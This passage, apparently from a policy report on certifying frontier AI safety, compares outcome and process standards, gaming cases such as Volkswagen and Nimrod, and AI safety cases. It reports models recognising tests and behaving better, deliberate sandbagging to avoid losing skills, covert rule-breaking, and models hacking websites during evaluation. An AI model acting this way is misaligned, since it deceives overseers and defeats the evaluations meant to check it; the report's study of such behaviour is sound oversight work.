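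A regulator can't certify that a model is safe from a range that wide, but the range is still useful. It shows researchers which estimate matters most, and so what to measure next, and it gives critics a particular number to dispute instead of the word "acceptable". Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that it is "a benefit, not a defect" if probabilities reveal how little ground there is for confidence before a system is deployed.

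The model also leaves out any route to disaster that nobody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so the missing routes could matter a good deal.

### Track records and Texas City

A certifier might prefer to trust a developer whose methods have worked before, an option Littlewood and Strigini also considered. If a method has succeeded on all of n projects and the observer knows nothing else about it, the expected chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models, that chance is 86 per cent, and the developer would need 98 safe models in a row to reach 99 per cent. The formula also assumes that somebody knows the earlier models met the target, but nobody knows this when the limit is one in ten million.

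A company can build a longer record by counting smaller accidents, but that record may not measure the risk of a major one. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that this rate had misled BP about the danger of a major accident.

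Handrails and hard hats prevent many everyday injuries at a refinery, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing, so the injury rate can improve while alarms and gauges fall into disrepair. An AI developer could likewise halve the number of insulting or wrong answers its model gives without making the model any less useful to someone building a weapon. Progress can be uneven even among fairly similar accidents. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

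Small events are informative about a catastrophe when they could have developed into one. Flammable vapour had escaped from the same stack at Texas City in earlier years, and that should have worried BP much more than a minor injury such as a sprained ankle. For a frontier model, the equivalent might be a correct answer about one difficult step in making a weapon, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that switches off its own monitoring during a harmless job. Regulators have good reason to collect such cases. If a developer reports none, they still have to ask how many chances there were for one to occur and whether anybody would have noticed.

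### Which rates can anyone measure?

The rate of a harm can be measured if the harm happens often enough to count, people notice it, society can bear the cases being counted, and the causes stay roughly the same. The table applies these conditions to some harms from AI.

| Harm | Measurable rate? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code or wrong factual answers | Yes, before release | Testers can check thousands of ordinary requests |
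| Injuries in self-driving taxi crashes | Yes, mostly after release | Crashes are visible and each does limited damage |
| AI agents deleting files or breaking rules in routine work | Yes, if logs record what they did | Such events are frequent, but some may go unnoticed |
| Dangerous answers to known jailbreaks | Yes, for those jailbreaks | Attackers keep inventing new ones |
| Novices getting further with a dangerous task | Roughly | Trials are small and use stand-in tasks |
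| A mass-casualty attack with a model's help | No | There are too few cases, and the rate depends on the attackers |
| Developers losing control of a model | No | There is no record to count, and future models will differ |

A regulator could enforce an outcome standard for the first three harms much as it would for cars or food. For jailbreaks and help to novices, it could limit the measured score, but it would need a risk model to estimate deaths from that score. For a mass-casualty attack or loss of control, it could set a legal limit of one in ten million, but a developer's claim to have met that limit would be an expert judgement and should be labelled as one on any certificate.

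A process standard doesn't necessarily work any better. Aviation authorities faced an untestable target and certified good development practice instead. Some people have cited Littlewood and Strigini's work to defend that choice, but the two reject that argument. They found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chance of success, so a developer that follows all of them may still have built a dangerous system.

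## How can each standard be gamed?

A developer can game an outcome standard by improving the measured result without making the system safer, or a process standard by completing the required steps without seriously looking for danger. A frontier model can also spoil a test on its own by recognising it and behaving differently, and the developer may not know. Nobody has good evidence on which standard is gamed more often, but outsiders can usually expose a false result more easily than a procedure followed only for show.

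### Six weaknesses in machine document review

Guha and colleagues studied technology-assisted review (TAR) the way security researchers study software, by asking how somebody could sabotage it, and identified six weaknesses. A careless lawyer can cause most of the same failures by accident, and Guha and colleagues think intent is "nearly impossible to discern". Each weakness has a counterpart in AI model testing.

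| Weakness | In document review | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Biased examples | Lawyers train the software on examples that lack one kind of document, so it misses that kind | Testers ask about familiar dangers in English and learn little about other dangers or languages |
| Misleading data | Altered, duplicated or badly scanned documents lead the software to misjudge them | Misleading text leads an automated grader to pass a dangerous answer |
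| Hidden stratification | One model handles several requests and neglects the smallest | A model behaves safely in common situations and dangerously in a rare one |
| Early stopping | The search ends before it reaches an unusual group of documents | Testers give up before they find a dangerous ability |
| Weak metrics | Lawyers report one overall figure, which can look good despite poor results for some documents | Developers report one average safety score, which can look good despite failures in one subject |
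| Private benchmarks | A company that is often in court learns from old cases where each tool fails | A developer learns from unpublished tests which evaluations its models pass easily |

Guha and colleagues illustrate the weaknesses with a patent dispute between the chip-makers Qualcomm and Broadcom. Qualcomm denied taking part in an industry group called the Joint Video Team. At trial, Broadcom revealed that Qualcomm had failed to hand over 21 emails from the group's mailing list, and new searches found thousands more relevant documents.

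Qualcomm had not used TAR, so Guha and colleagues ran a small simulation of how TAR might miss such evidence. They put the notes of a Joint Video Team meeting among 1,329 irrelevant emails, gave the software one relevant email to learn from, and had it label one document per round. The software classified the notes as irrelevant with high confidence until about round 400, so a team that stopped at round 300 would have missed them.

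The exact number means little because it comes from one very simple model. But people who test AI models have the same difficulty, since 300 failed attempts to draw out a dangerous ability don't show whether a 400th would succeed.

### Good averages, bad parts

As an example of hidden stratification, suppose a company uses one model to answer two requests. Its files contain 9,000 documents on topic A and 1,000 on topic B.

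| | Responsive documents | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 9,000 | 8,800 | 98% |
| Topic B | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Both | 10,000 | 8,900 | 89% |

The search missed nine-tenths of topic B, but its overall recall of 89 per cent is still well above the 70 to 80 per cent in the Broiler Chicken order. Overall recall would have been 88 per cent even if the search had found nothing on topic B.

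This can happen because software learns whatever helps with most of its examples. Guha and colleagues describe models for reading chest X-rays that often failed when the image showed no chest drain. The models had probably learned to look for the drain, which is a treatment, instead of the disease. How often the problem affects document review is less clear. In Cormack and Grossman's simulations, software that kept learning from each batch of documents reached high recall on every part of a mixed topic. Guha and colleagues think researchers need to test this on more kinds of data.

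A similar dispute arose in Epic Games v. Apple. The plaintiffs said that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of a single automatically generated email. They warned that Apple could report recall above 75 per cent while finding only 57 per cent of everything else. If the other 1.6 million documents were 57 per cent of those that existed, there were about 2.8 million, and overall recall would be 3.8 million out of 5 million, or 76 per cent. The two sides had already agreed to exclude such bulk emails from the calculation, but they still argued about it.

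An average safety score has the same weakness. A developer might test its model with 10,000 harmful requests, of which 9,900 concern common problems such as fraud and 100 concern dangerous viruses. If the model refuses 99 per cent of the first group but only 40 of the 100 requests about viruses, its overall refusal rate is 98.4 per cent. Refusing all 100 would raise the rate by only 0.6 points, to 99 per cent, so a model that usually helps with dangerous viruses scores almost the same as one that never does.

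### Cars, loans and coding tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test. According to Yacobucci's *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015), the software activated certain emissions controls during the test but not in regular driving. Volkswagen admitted installing it in nearly half a million cars in the United States, and later admitted that the deception extended to 11 million vehicles worldwide.

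Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring exhaust outside the laboratory. They found that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the expected level (quoted in Fortune, 2015).

Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, compare Volkswagen's emissions cheating with a similar 1998 case, in which makers of heavy-duty diesel engines agreed to pay $83 million. Those engines met the limits in the official test but polluted much more during steady motorway driving. The judgment against Volkswagen was $14.7 billion. The law already forbade "defeat devices", as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* points out, so a ban on cheating was not enough to prevent it.

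Banks have gamed a standard that relied on their own estimates of risk. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. From 2007, German banks could choose to use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, and a lower estimate reduced the capital they needed. Supervisors had to approve every model before a bank could use it for this purpose.

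Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked those estimates by comparing different banks' estimates for the same firm. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so a firm might have a loan from one bank whose estimate affected that bank's capital requirement and a loan from another whose estimate didn't. Both banks were estimating the firm's chance of defaulting within a year, but the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower.

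They calculated that if regulators had used actual default rates instead, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent, more capital for these loans. The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. Banks that were short of capital, and so had more to gain from low estimates, also made lower ones.

Banks' estimates for existing loans barely changed when those loans moved to the new system, but the problem was worse in loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible, but they think the most natural one is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements.

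The EU's code of practice allows AI developers to estimate their own models' risk. A developer that does so is in a similar position to those banks, but researchers have no equivalent of yearly defaults to check its estimates against.

A test can also become misleading without anyone trying to cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI developers widely used to measure their models' coding ability. OpenAI created it in 2024 and used it partly to track risks under its safety framework. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

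The problems came from public code, which developers also use to train their models. OpenAI became suspicious after GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. It then had one model question three others, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, about the test. All three could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of some problems.

The problems seemed impossible because the marking was faulty. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the question. If nobody could solve those 82 problems without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

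For a certifier, it matters whether an error makes a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that has already seen the questions in a test of weapons knowledge will look more capable than it is, which is a fairly safe mistake. In a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, having seen the questions would make it look safer than it is. Marking correct answers as wrong is most dangerous in a weapons test, because the model will seem to lack knowledge that it has.

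Developers want high scores on coding tests, which help them sell the model, and low scores on tests of weapons knowledge, which let them release it with fewer safeguards. A certifier should therefore ask whether the developer gave the model as much time, as many attempts and as good a set of tools in the weapons tests as in the coding tests.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a frontier model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

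Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that training OpenAI's o3 model not to lie or secretly break rules reduced such behaviour from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. But the retrained model's written reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited that reasoning, they found that awareness of a test made bad behaviour less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

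Anthropic reported similar evidence in its system card (the document of test results that accompanies a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's output included suspicions that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated auditor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with those suspicions, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In February 2026 Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment, because the model's output referred to being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

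These rates don't apply to newer models, and they count only suspicions stated in a model's output. A model that recognised a test without mentioning it would be counted the same as one that didn't recognise it.

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In an Apollo experiment published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took an arithmetic test after reading that a score above 50 per cent would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. It got 34 per cent right, compared with 99 per cent when it had a reason to do well. Apollo designed the experiment to elicit sandbagging, so the result shows that it is possible but not how common it is.

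Sandbagging is difficult to detect. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute formed two teams. One trained five models, some of which hid their abilities, and the other tried to work out which ones but could not do so reliably. Retraining a model on a single correct answer brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to a certifier, who can just use the higher score.

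Gaming by the model and gaming by the developer call for different responses. A regulator can fine a dishonest developer, question its staff and read its emails. But if the model games a test, an honest developer may submit a false result with its records in order. A process standard would catch this only if it required the developer to check whether the model recognised that it was being tested. To catch it under an outcome standard, the certifier would have to measure behaviour that the model didn't associate with a test.

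### Paperwork in place of inquiry

In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

The official inquiry, Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. The company gave the impression at the handover meetings that it had finished the work. The ministry's team didn't read the reports carefully and later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without having read any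 of BAE Systems' reports.

Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case was meant to test this assumption, but the review found that it had become a "tickbox" exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how this happens more generally. Consultants who had never seen an aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their fees. The engineers who maintained the Nimrod had no part in its safety case, and few knew it existed. Auditors tended to check the procedure rather than the substance. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who said that people "seldom asked" whether a safety case was adequate. The auditors that Illinois will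 require for frontier developers don't have to ask that question either.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable". He recommended calling them "Risk Cases" so that writers would start by looking for danger. He also recommended giving front-line staff a major role in writing them.

Food safety plans can fail in the same way. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* compares the Nimrod safety case with a butcher's false hygiene plan, which inspectors had passed. It was a HACCP plan, like those of American meat plants. The butcher's meat caused an *E. coli* outbreak in South Wales in 2005 that killed a five-year-old boy.

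The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a less deliberate form of the problem. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but did not specify how employers should comply. Many wrote policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Edelman called these measures symbolic compliance when they signaled commitment to the law without necessarily changing who got hired or promoted.

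Edelman and colleagues (2011) studied 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated these symbolic structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the structures worked. Judges were most likely to do this when the plaintiffs had little power, or when the case turned on features of the organisation that judges could not observe directly. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. The possible victims of a catastrophe have little influence over a developer, and a certifier can't directly observe whether the developer's safety team has any influence.

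Some procedures do improve outcomes. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied 708 American employers and found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Employers made more progress when they made a particular person or committee responsible for the result. The researchers could tell which procedures worked better only because they could count the managers from each group.

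### Which standard attracts more gaming?

The evidence doesn't settle which standard is gamed more, because researchers know only about the cases that were discovered, and gaming an outcome standard is easier to discover. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a car's exhaust on an ordinary road, and economists can compare a bank's estimates with its defaults. Exposing a hollow safety case requires someone who understands the aircraft to read it closely, and nobody did that for the Nimrod in time. A list of scandals will therefore tend to make outcome standards look worse than they are.

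Guha and colleagues say they lack the data to tell whether parties often abuse technology-assisted review (TAR) of documents. Courts rarely punish lawyers for breaking the discovery rules, but that may only be because nobody can reliably measure compliance.

The bank study is the strongest evidence because it compares estimates for the same firm in the same year. It suggests discretion matters more than whether a rule concerns process or outcomes. German banks could use a basic version of the new system, in which they estimated only the chance of default, or an advanced version, in which they also estimated how much they would lose. The gap between required capital and actual losses was wider under the advanced version. The Nimrod case also involved discretion, because the people who wanted to finish the job decided whether they had done it properly.

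Frontier developers have a great deal of discretion under either standard, since they write their own frameworks and often run their own tests.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to keep the test secret, so that developers can't train on the questions. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers mark. But a question may stop being secret the first time a certifier sends it to a model on the developer's computers. Secrecy also makes faulty marking harder to find. Three experts checked each SWE-bench Verified problem before its release and still missed many of the flaws. And secrecy doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without having seen the questions.

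Scoring each subject separately would expose the failure on topic B, or the model that helps with dangerous viruses. Guha and colleagues recommend separate recall figures for each request, and software that groups similar documents to reveal categories nobody had thought of. But separate scores require many more tests. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 clean results to show that a model fails less than 1 per cent of the time in one subject, so 50 subjects would need about 15,000. And if each subject has a 5 per cent chance of failing its check through bad luck, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 will, so the developer could dismiss a real failure as chance.

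Someone other than the developer should also choose the sample. The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen because they chose where to drive. QinetiQ's role shows that formal independence isn't enough, so contracts should require certifiers to examine the evidence themselves. For an AI model, an independent sampler could check a random selection of real conversations, with personal details removed. This would also reduce evaluation awareness, because real conversations don't look like tests. But it would reveal little about mass-casualty attacks, because very few users attempt them.

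A developer that reports only its best result can pass an unsafe model by luck, just as a legal team can pass a validation check by repeating it. Medical researchers limit this problem by registering a trial before they start it. AI developers could likewise register each safety test with the certifier before running it, then report every result. They should also supply the raw counts, which allowed the passengers in the airline case to notice that United's figures were wrong. Guha and colleagues also suggest comparing a party's chosen settings with those it used in earlier cases and asking it to explain any change.

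It is hard to decide which tests a developer must report. Developers run huge numbers of informal tests while they train a model, and a duty to report all of them would give the certifier more data than it could review. If the duty covers only formal tests, a developer can practice privately on informal ones until it expects to pass.

California's law already gives some safety staff whistleblower protection. Such protection helps most against process gaming, because employees often know when a procedure is empty. An engineer at BAE Systems could have told the ministry how many hazards remained open. Protection works only if the employee understands what is wrong and the person who receives the report can act on it. It can't help when the model is gaming the test and no employee has noticed.

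## What should a safety case have to show?

A safety case should have to show that a particular system, used in a particular way, poses less than a stated level of risk. Records of careful work can give a reviewer reason to trust the evidence, but they don't measure the risk. The developer should also have to name the doubts that would defeat its argument and explain what it has done about them.

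### The parts of a case

In 2024 Buhl and colleagues gave an early account of how safety cases could work for frontier AI. They took the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence. They assume a system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

Following a safety framework isn't enough by itself. If the framework allows the release of any model that scores below 20 per cent on a weapons test, the developer also has to explain why a model that scores 19 per cent is safe enough.

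The developer can argue that the model cannot cause serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. Buhl and colleagues expected early cases to rely on the first argument, and warned that nobody had well-established methods for supporting the others.

The table shows the parts of a case, with examples from an imaginary one about biological weapons.

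| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the developer wants to show | Releasing the model adds less than 0.001 expected attacks a year |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | An attack needs a difficult laboratory step, and the model gives little help with it |
| Evidence | Supplies the facts | Results of a trial with 800 volunteers |
| Context | Limits where and when the claim applies | Paying customers, current tools, the next 12 months |
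| Defeater | Names a doubt that would undermine the case if it were true | The volunteers didn't get the best out of the model |

Trial results, the share of jailbreaks a filter blocks, and logs of what users did are evidence about the system itself. Such evidence can support a claim about how the system behaves in conditions like those in which it was collected.

Other evidence describes how people built and tested the system. A record of who ran a test and how hard they tried can support a claim that the testing was honest and thorough. It can't show how large the risk is unless something else connects that way of working to safe results. A mathematical proof could do this, as could a long history of similar systems, but frontier AI has no such history.

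### A worked fragment

Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model for a year would add less than 0.001 to the expected number of biological attacks that kill 1,000 or more people. That limit is equivalent to an average of one extra attack every 1,000 years. The figures in this example are invented, and the limit is 10,000 times looser than the one in Buhl and colleagues' illustration, because no trial could provide useful evidence about theirs.

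The developer argues in steps:

- Experts estimate that one group a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help.
- Every group must get past a difficult laboratory step. Experts think a group that does so has a 1 in 100 chance of completing the rest.
- The model raises the share of groups that get past the step by less than 10 percentage points.

Multiplying these gives 1 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, so the claim holds if all three steps are true.

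For the third step, the developer has results from a trial with a harmless version of the laboratory work, in which 20 of 400 volunteers succeeded without the model (5 per cent) and 28 of 400 succeeded with it (7 per cent). The increase is 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −1 to 5. Even at the top of that interval, the model would add about 0.0005 attacks a year, half the limit.

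The developer also has a process record, the trial log, which shows that the volunteers used a version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous requests and that the testers taught them how to prompt it. The log supports an unstated assumption in the argument, that real attackers couldn't get much more out of the model than the volunteers did, but it doesn't measure the model's effect.

Suppose the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability because they never let it look at photographs of the volunteers' experiments. The 7 per cent then shows only that the model can help at least that much, so it can't support a claim about the most the model could help. Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, but the developer no longer has a case, because the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe.

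A second trial, with photographs, might find that 100 of 400 volunteers succeed. The increase would then be 20 percentage points and the added risk 0.002 attacks a year, twice the limit. The first trial's numbers and its entire log would still be correct. Its confidence interval would not have reflected this higher risk, because it accounts only for chance differences in which volunteers took part.

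The developer could have prepared for this by working out how wrong the trial could be before the claim failed. The claim fails once 15 per cent of volunteers succeed with the model, roughly double the measured figure. A reviewer can then ask whether better tools might double the model's usefulness within the year. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes such a buffer, which allows for a year of better prompting and software tools and for some extra training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

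A high score needs much less support from the log. If half the volunteers had succeeded with the model in a fair trial, the developer couldn't defend its claim by admitting that the testers had made little effort.

Reviewers should challenge the other steps too. If the chance of completing the rest of the attack were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, even the measured 2-point increase would exceed the limit. How much a model "adds" also depends on what it is compared with. If an equally capable rival is already on sale, each developer can truthfully say its own model adds almost nothing, however dangerous the models are together.

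### How reviewers attacked a real case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both a basic understanding of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

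*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review that six people worked on for about a day a week over three months.

The reviewers could accept every test result and still dispute the argument, so they looked for cases of severe harm that had needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a coding error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. If one bad change can do this much damage, a model with the same access may not need to be good at deception to cause severe harm, and a low stealth score would give little assurance that it is safe.

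CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss falls short of the reviewers' minimum for severe harm. The reviewers set that minimum, which included losses above $1 billion, because DeepMind hadn't defined the term. DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, and that a saboteur has more to hide than an honest engineer. But DeepMind had offered little evidence for its premise beyond a short comparison with human employees.

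The reviewers also criticized the case's context because they couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or also the tools attached to it, which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model, or how long the case would stay valid. How long it stays valid matters because developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities that, according to the case, the model lacks. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to make any decision. Still, the reviewers could find these problems only because DeepMind had published a clear argument.

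### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the longest series of documents resembling safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an outside one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

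A safety case needs adequate evidence as well as a correct conclusion, as a later review shows. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. A certifier in that position should send the case back, because it may not have such evidence for the next model.

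By August the argument about misalignment had grown to eight main claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that its list of threats is sufficient. It also names possible defeaters, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

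In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the disclosure but doubts several of the claims. He points out that many of the eight claims would fail together if the models had strong covert abilities, so they are not separate protections. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. By his account, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. He says the company found out only when it looked back after similar trouble at OpenAI.

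METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since a warning should come before the danger. But a developer that has promised to act at a threshold should still act once its models reach it.

### Building the case from the start

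In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that most safety cases for frontier AI begin too late. The developer trains a model, tests it, and then argues that it's safe to release because the tests found no problem serious enough to prevent release. They say that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

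Under this proposal, developers would start the safety case at the design stage and maintain it until they retire the system. They would keep a hazard log listing each known danger and what they are doing about it. They would try to remove each danger, then reduce any they couldn't remove. A named risk owner would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

In their example, a model can help with weapons because its training data includes relevant science. The developer can't remove all of it, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including side effects such as more flattery of users.

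This would strengthen the biological weapons fragment. If the developer had removed most virology papers from the training data, that would be a reason, independent of the volunteers, to expect low ability. A poor trial would then weaken the case less. But nobody knows how much less, and Feakins and colleagues give no figures for their example, so it can't show that the risk is below a limit. The Nimrod's safety case also recorded hazards, but many of them remained open.

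The criticism is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who described a safety case as a living document that developers should begin during development and update after release. The disagreement is clearer over "risk cases", in which a third party argues that the system is dangerous. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could read one alongside the developer's case. Feakins and colleagues say that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. The DeepMind review included counter-arguments of this kind and found serious gaps, which is some evidence in favour of risk cases, but it is only one review.

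### A case that allows some errors

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that is slightly better than people at AI research, so people can't easily check its work. The system works in an offline data centre, usually for about 12 hours at a time, and sends out something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

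To make it honest, the developer trains it through debate. One copy of the model defends an answer while another looks for weaknesses, and a simulation of a human judge decides who wins. The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy because an opponent can expose a false answer. The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game about as well as possible.
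2. Models that play this well give wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. The share stays below a limit, written ε, during real use, because the developer keeps training the system on debates about its actual work.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with that many errors.

If ε is 1 per cent and the system takes 1,000 actions in one run, it should make about 10 errors. The sketch's cautious assumption is that each error does as much harm as possible. Ten errors are probably tolerable if the system would need 50 bad actions to sabotage the research unnoticed, but the limit offers no protection if it would need only one.

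The argument therefore suits only work in which a few errors do little damage and the developer has time to retrain the system before the errors add up. Neither condition holds for biological weapons, because one correct answer about a difficult step might be enough to do serious damage, and retraining the model wouldn't take the answer back.

Like the error limit, recall permits some missed documents and doesn't show how much they matter. The error limit is weaker than recall in one respect, because it counts errors as a share of everything the system does, much as elusion counts misses as a share of all discarded documents. If only five of the 1,000 actions gave the system a chance to ruin an experiment, it could misbehave in all five and still have an error rate of 0.5 per cent. A misaligned system might also choose when to misbehave, whereas a document search normally misses things by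 accident.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. A model might deliberately avoid good strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody knows how to rule this out reliably. The judges might also share a human bias that the debaters exploit. The sketch is valuable because it tries to prove a link between how a developer trains a system and how often the system errs. With such a proof, a training record could support a claim about the system's error rate.

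### Who should have to prove what?

A certifier of frontier AI should make the developer prove its case, as the European court required in the Bulgarian data breach case, instead of making outsiders find a flaw first, as in Schulte v. LinkedIn.

The main objection is that a developer can't prove that nothing will go wrong. Experts disagree so much about catastrophic risk that a cautious regulator could find a reason to reject any model, and the public would lose the benefits. Buhl and colleagues accept part of this consequence. They think developers shouldn't deploy a sufficiently advanced system if nobody can make an adequate case for it.

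The objection is stronger against a regulator that never says how much proof is enough. Governor Hochul complained about similar vagueness in New York's original limit on risk. The regulator should therefore publish the level of risk and the kinds of evidence it will accept before the developer applies. A weak model could pass with a simple inability test, and developers would need to make more demanding arguments only for models that failed it.

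### Who should see the evidence?

Anthropic's outside reviewers have worked under different terms. For METR's preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), the company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview with a staff member and ten working days of access to the model. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

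By November METR had much deeper access, but the public could see less of what it relied on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is partly commercial and partly about safety, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. Details of a biological weapons trial could also help an attacker.

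Withholding parts of a safety case from the public is easier to defend if an independent reviewer has seen all of it. In Winfield, the judge looked at the city's methods in private. A certifier should see the unredacted case and choose which test records to inspect, as Judge Hixson did when he ordered a random sample from Uber. The public should at least learn the claims, the reviewer's conclusion and whether that conclusion depends on hidden evidence. METR had the right to disclose that last point. A certifier should not let a developer veto or edit its findings, except to remove material that really is dangerous or confidential.

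### What should reopen an accepted case?

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its filters against biological weapons hadn't been running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the gap affected platforms where outside contractors rated or talked to Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges without the filters. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody saw a warning.

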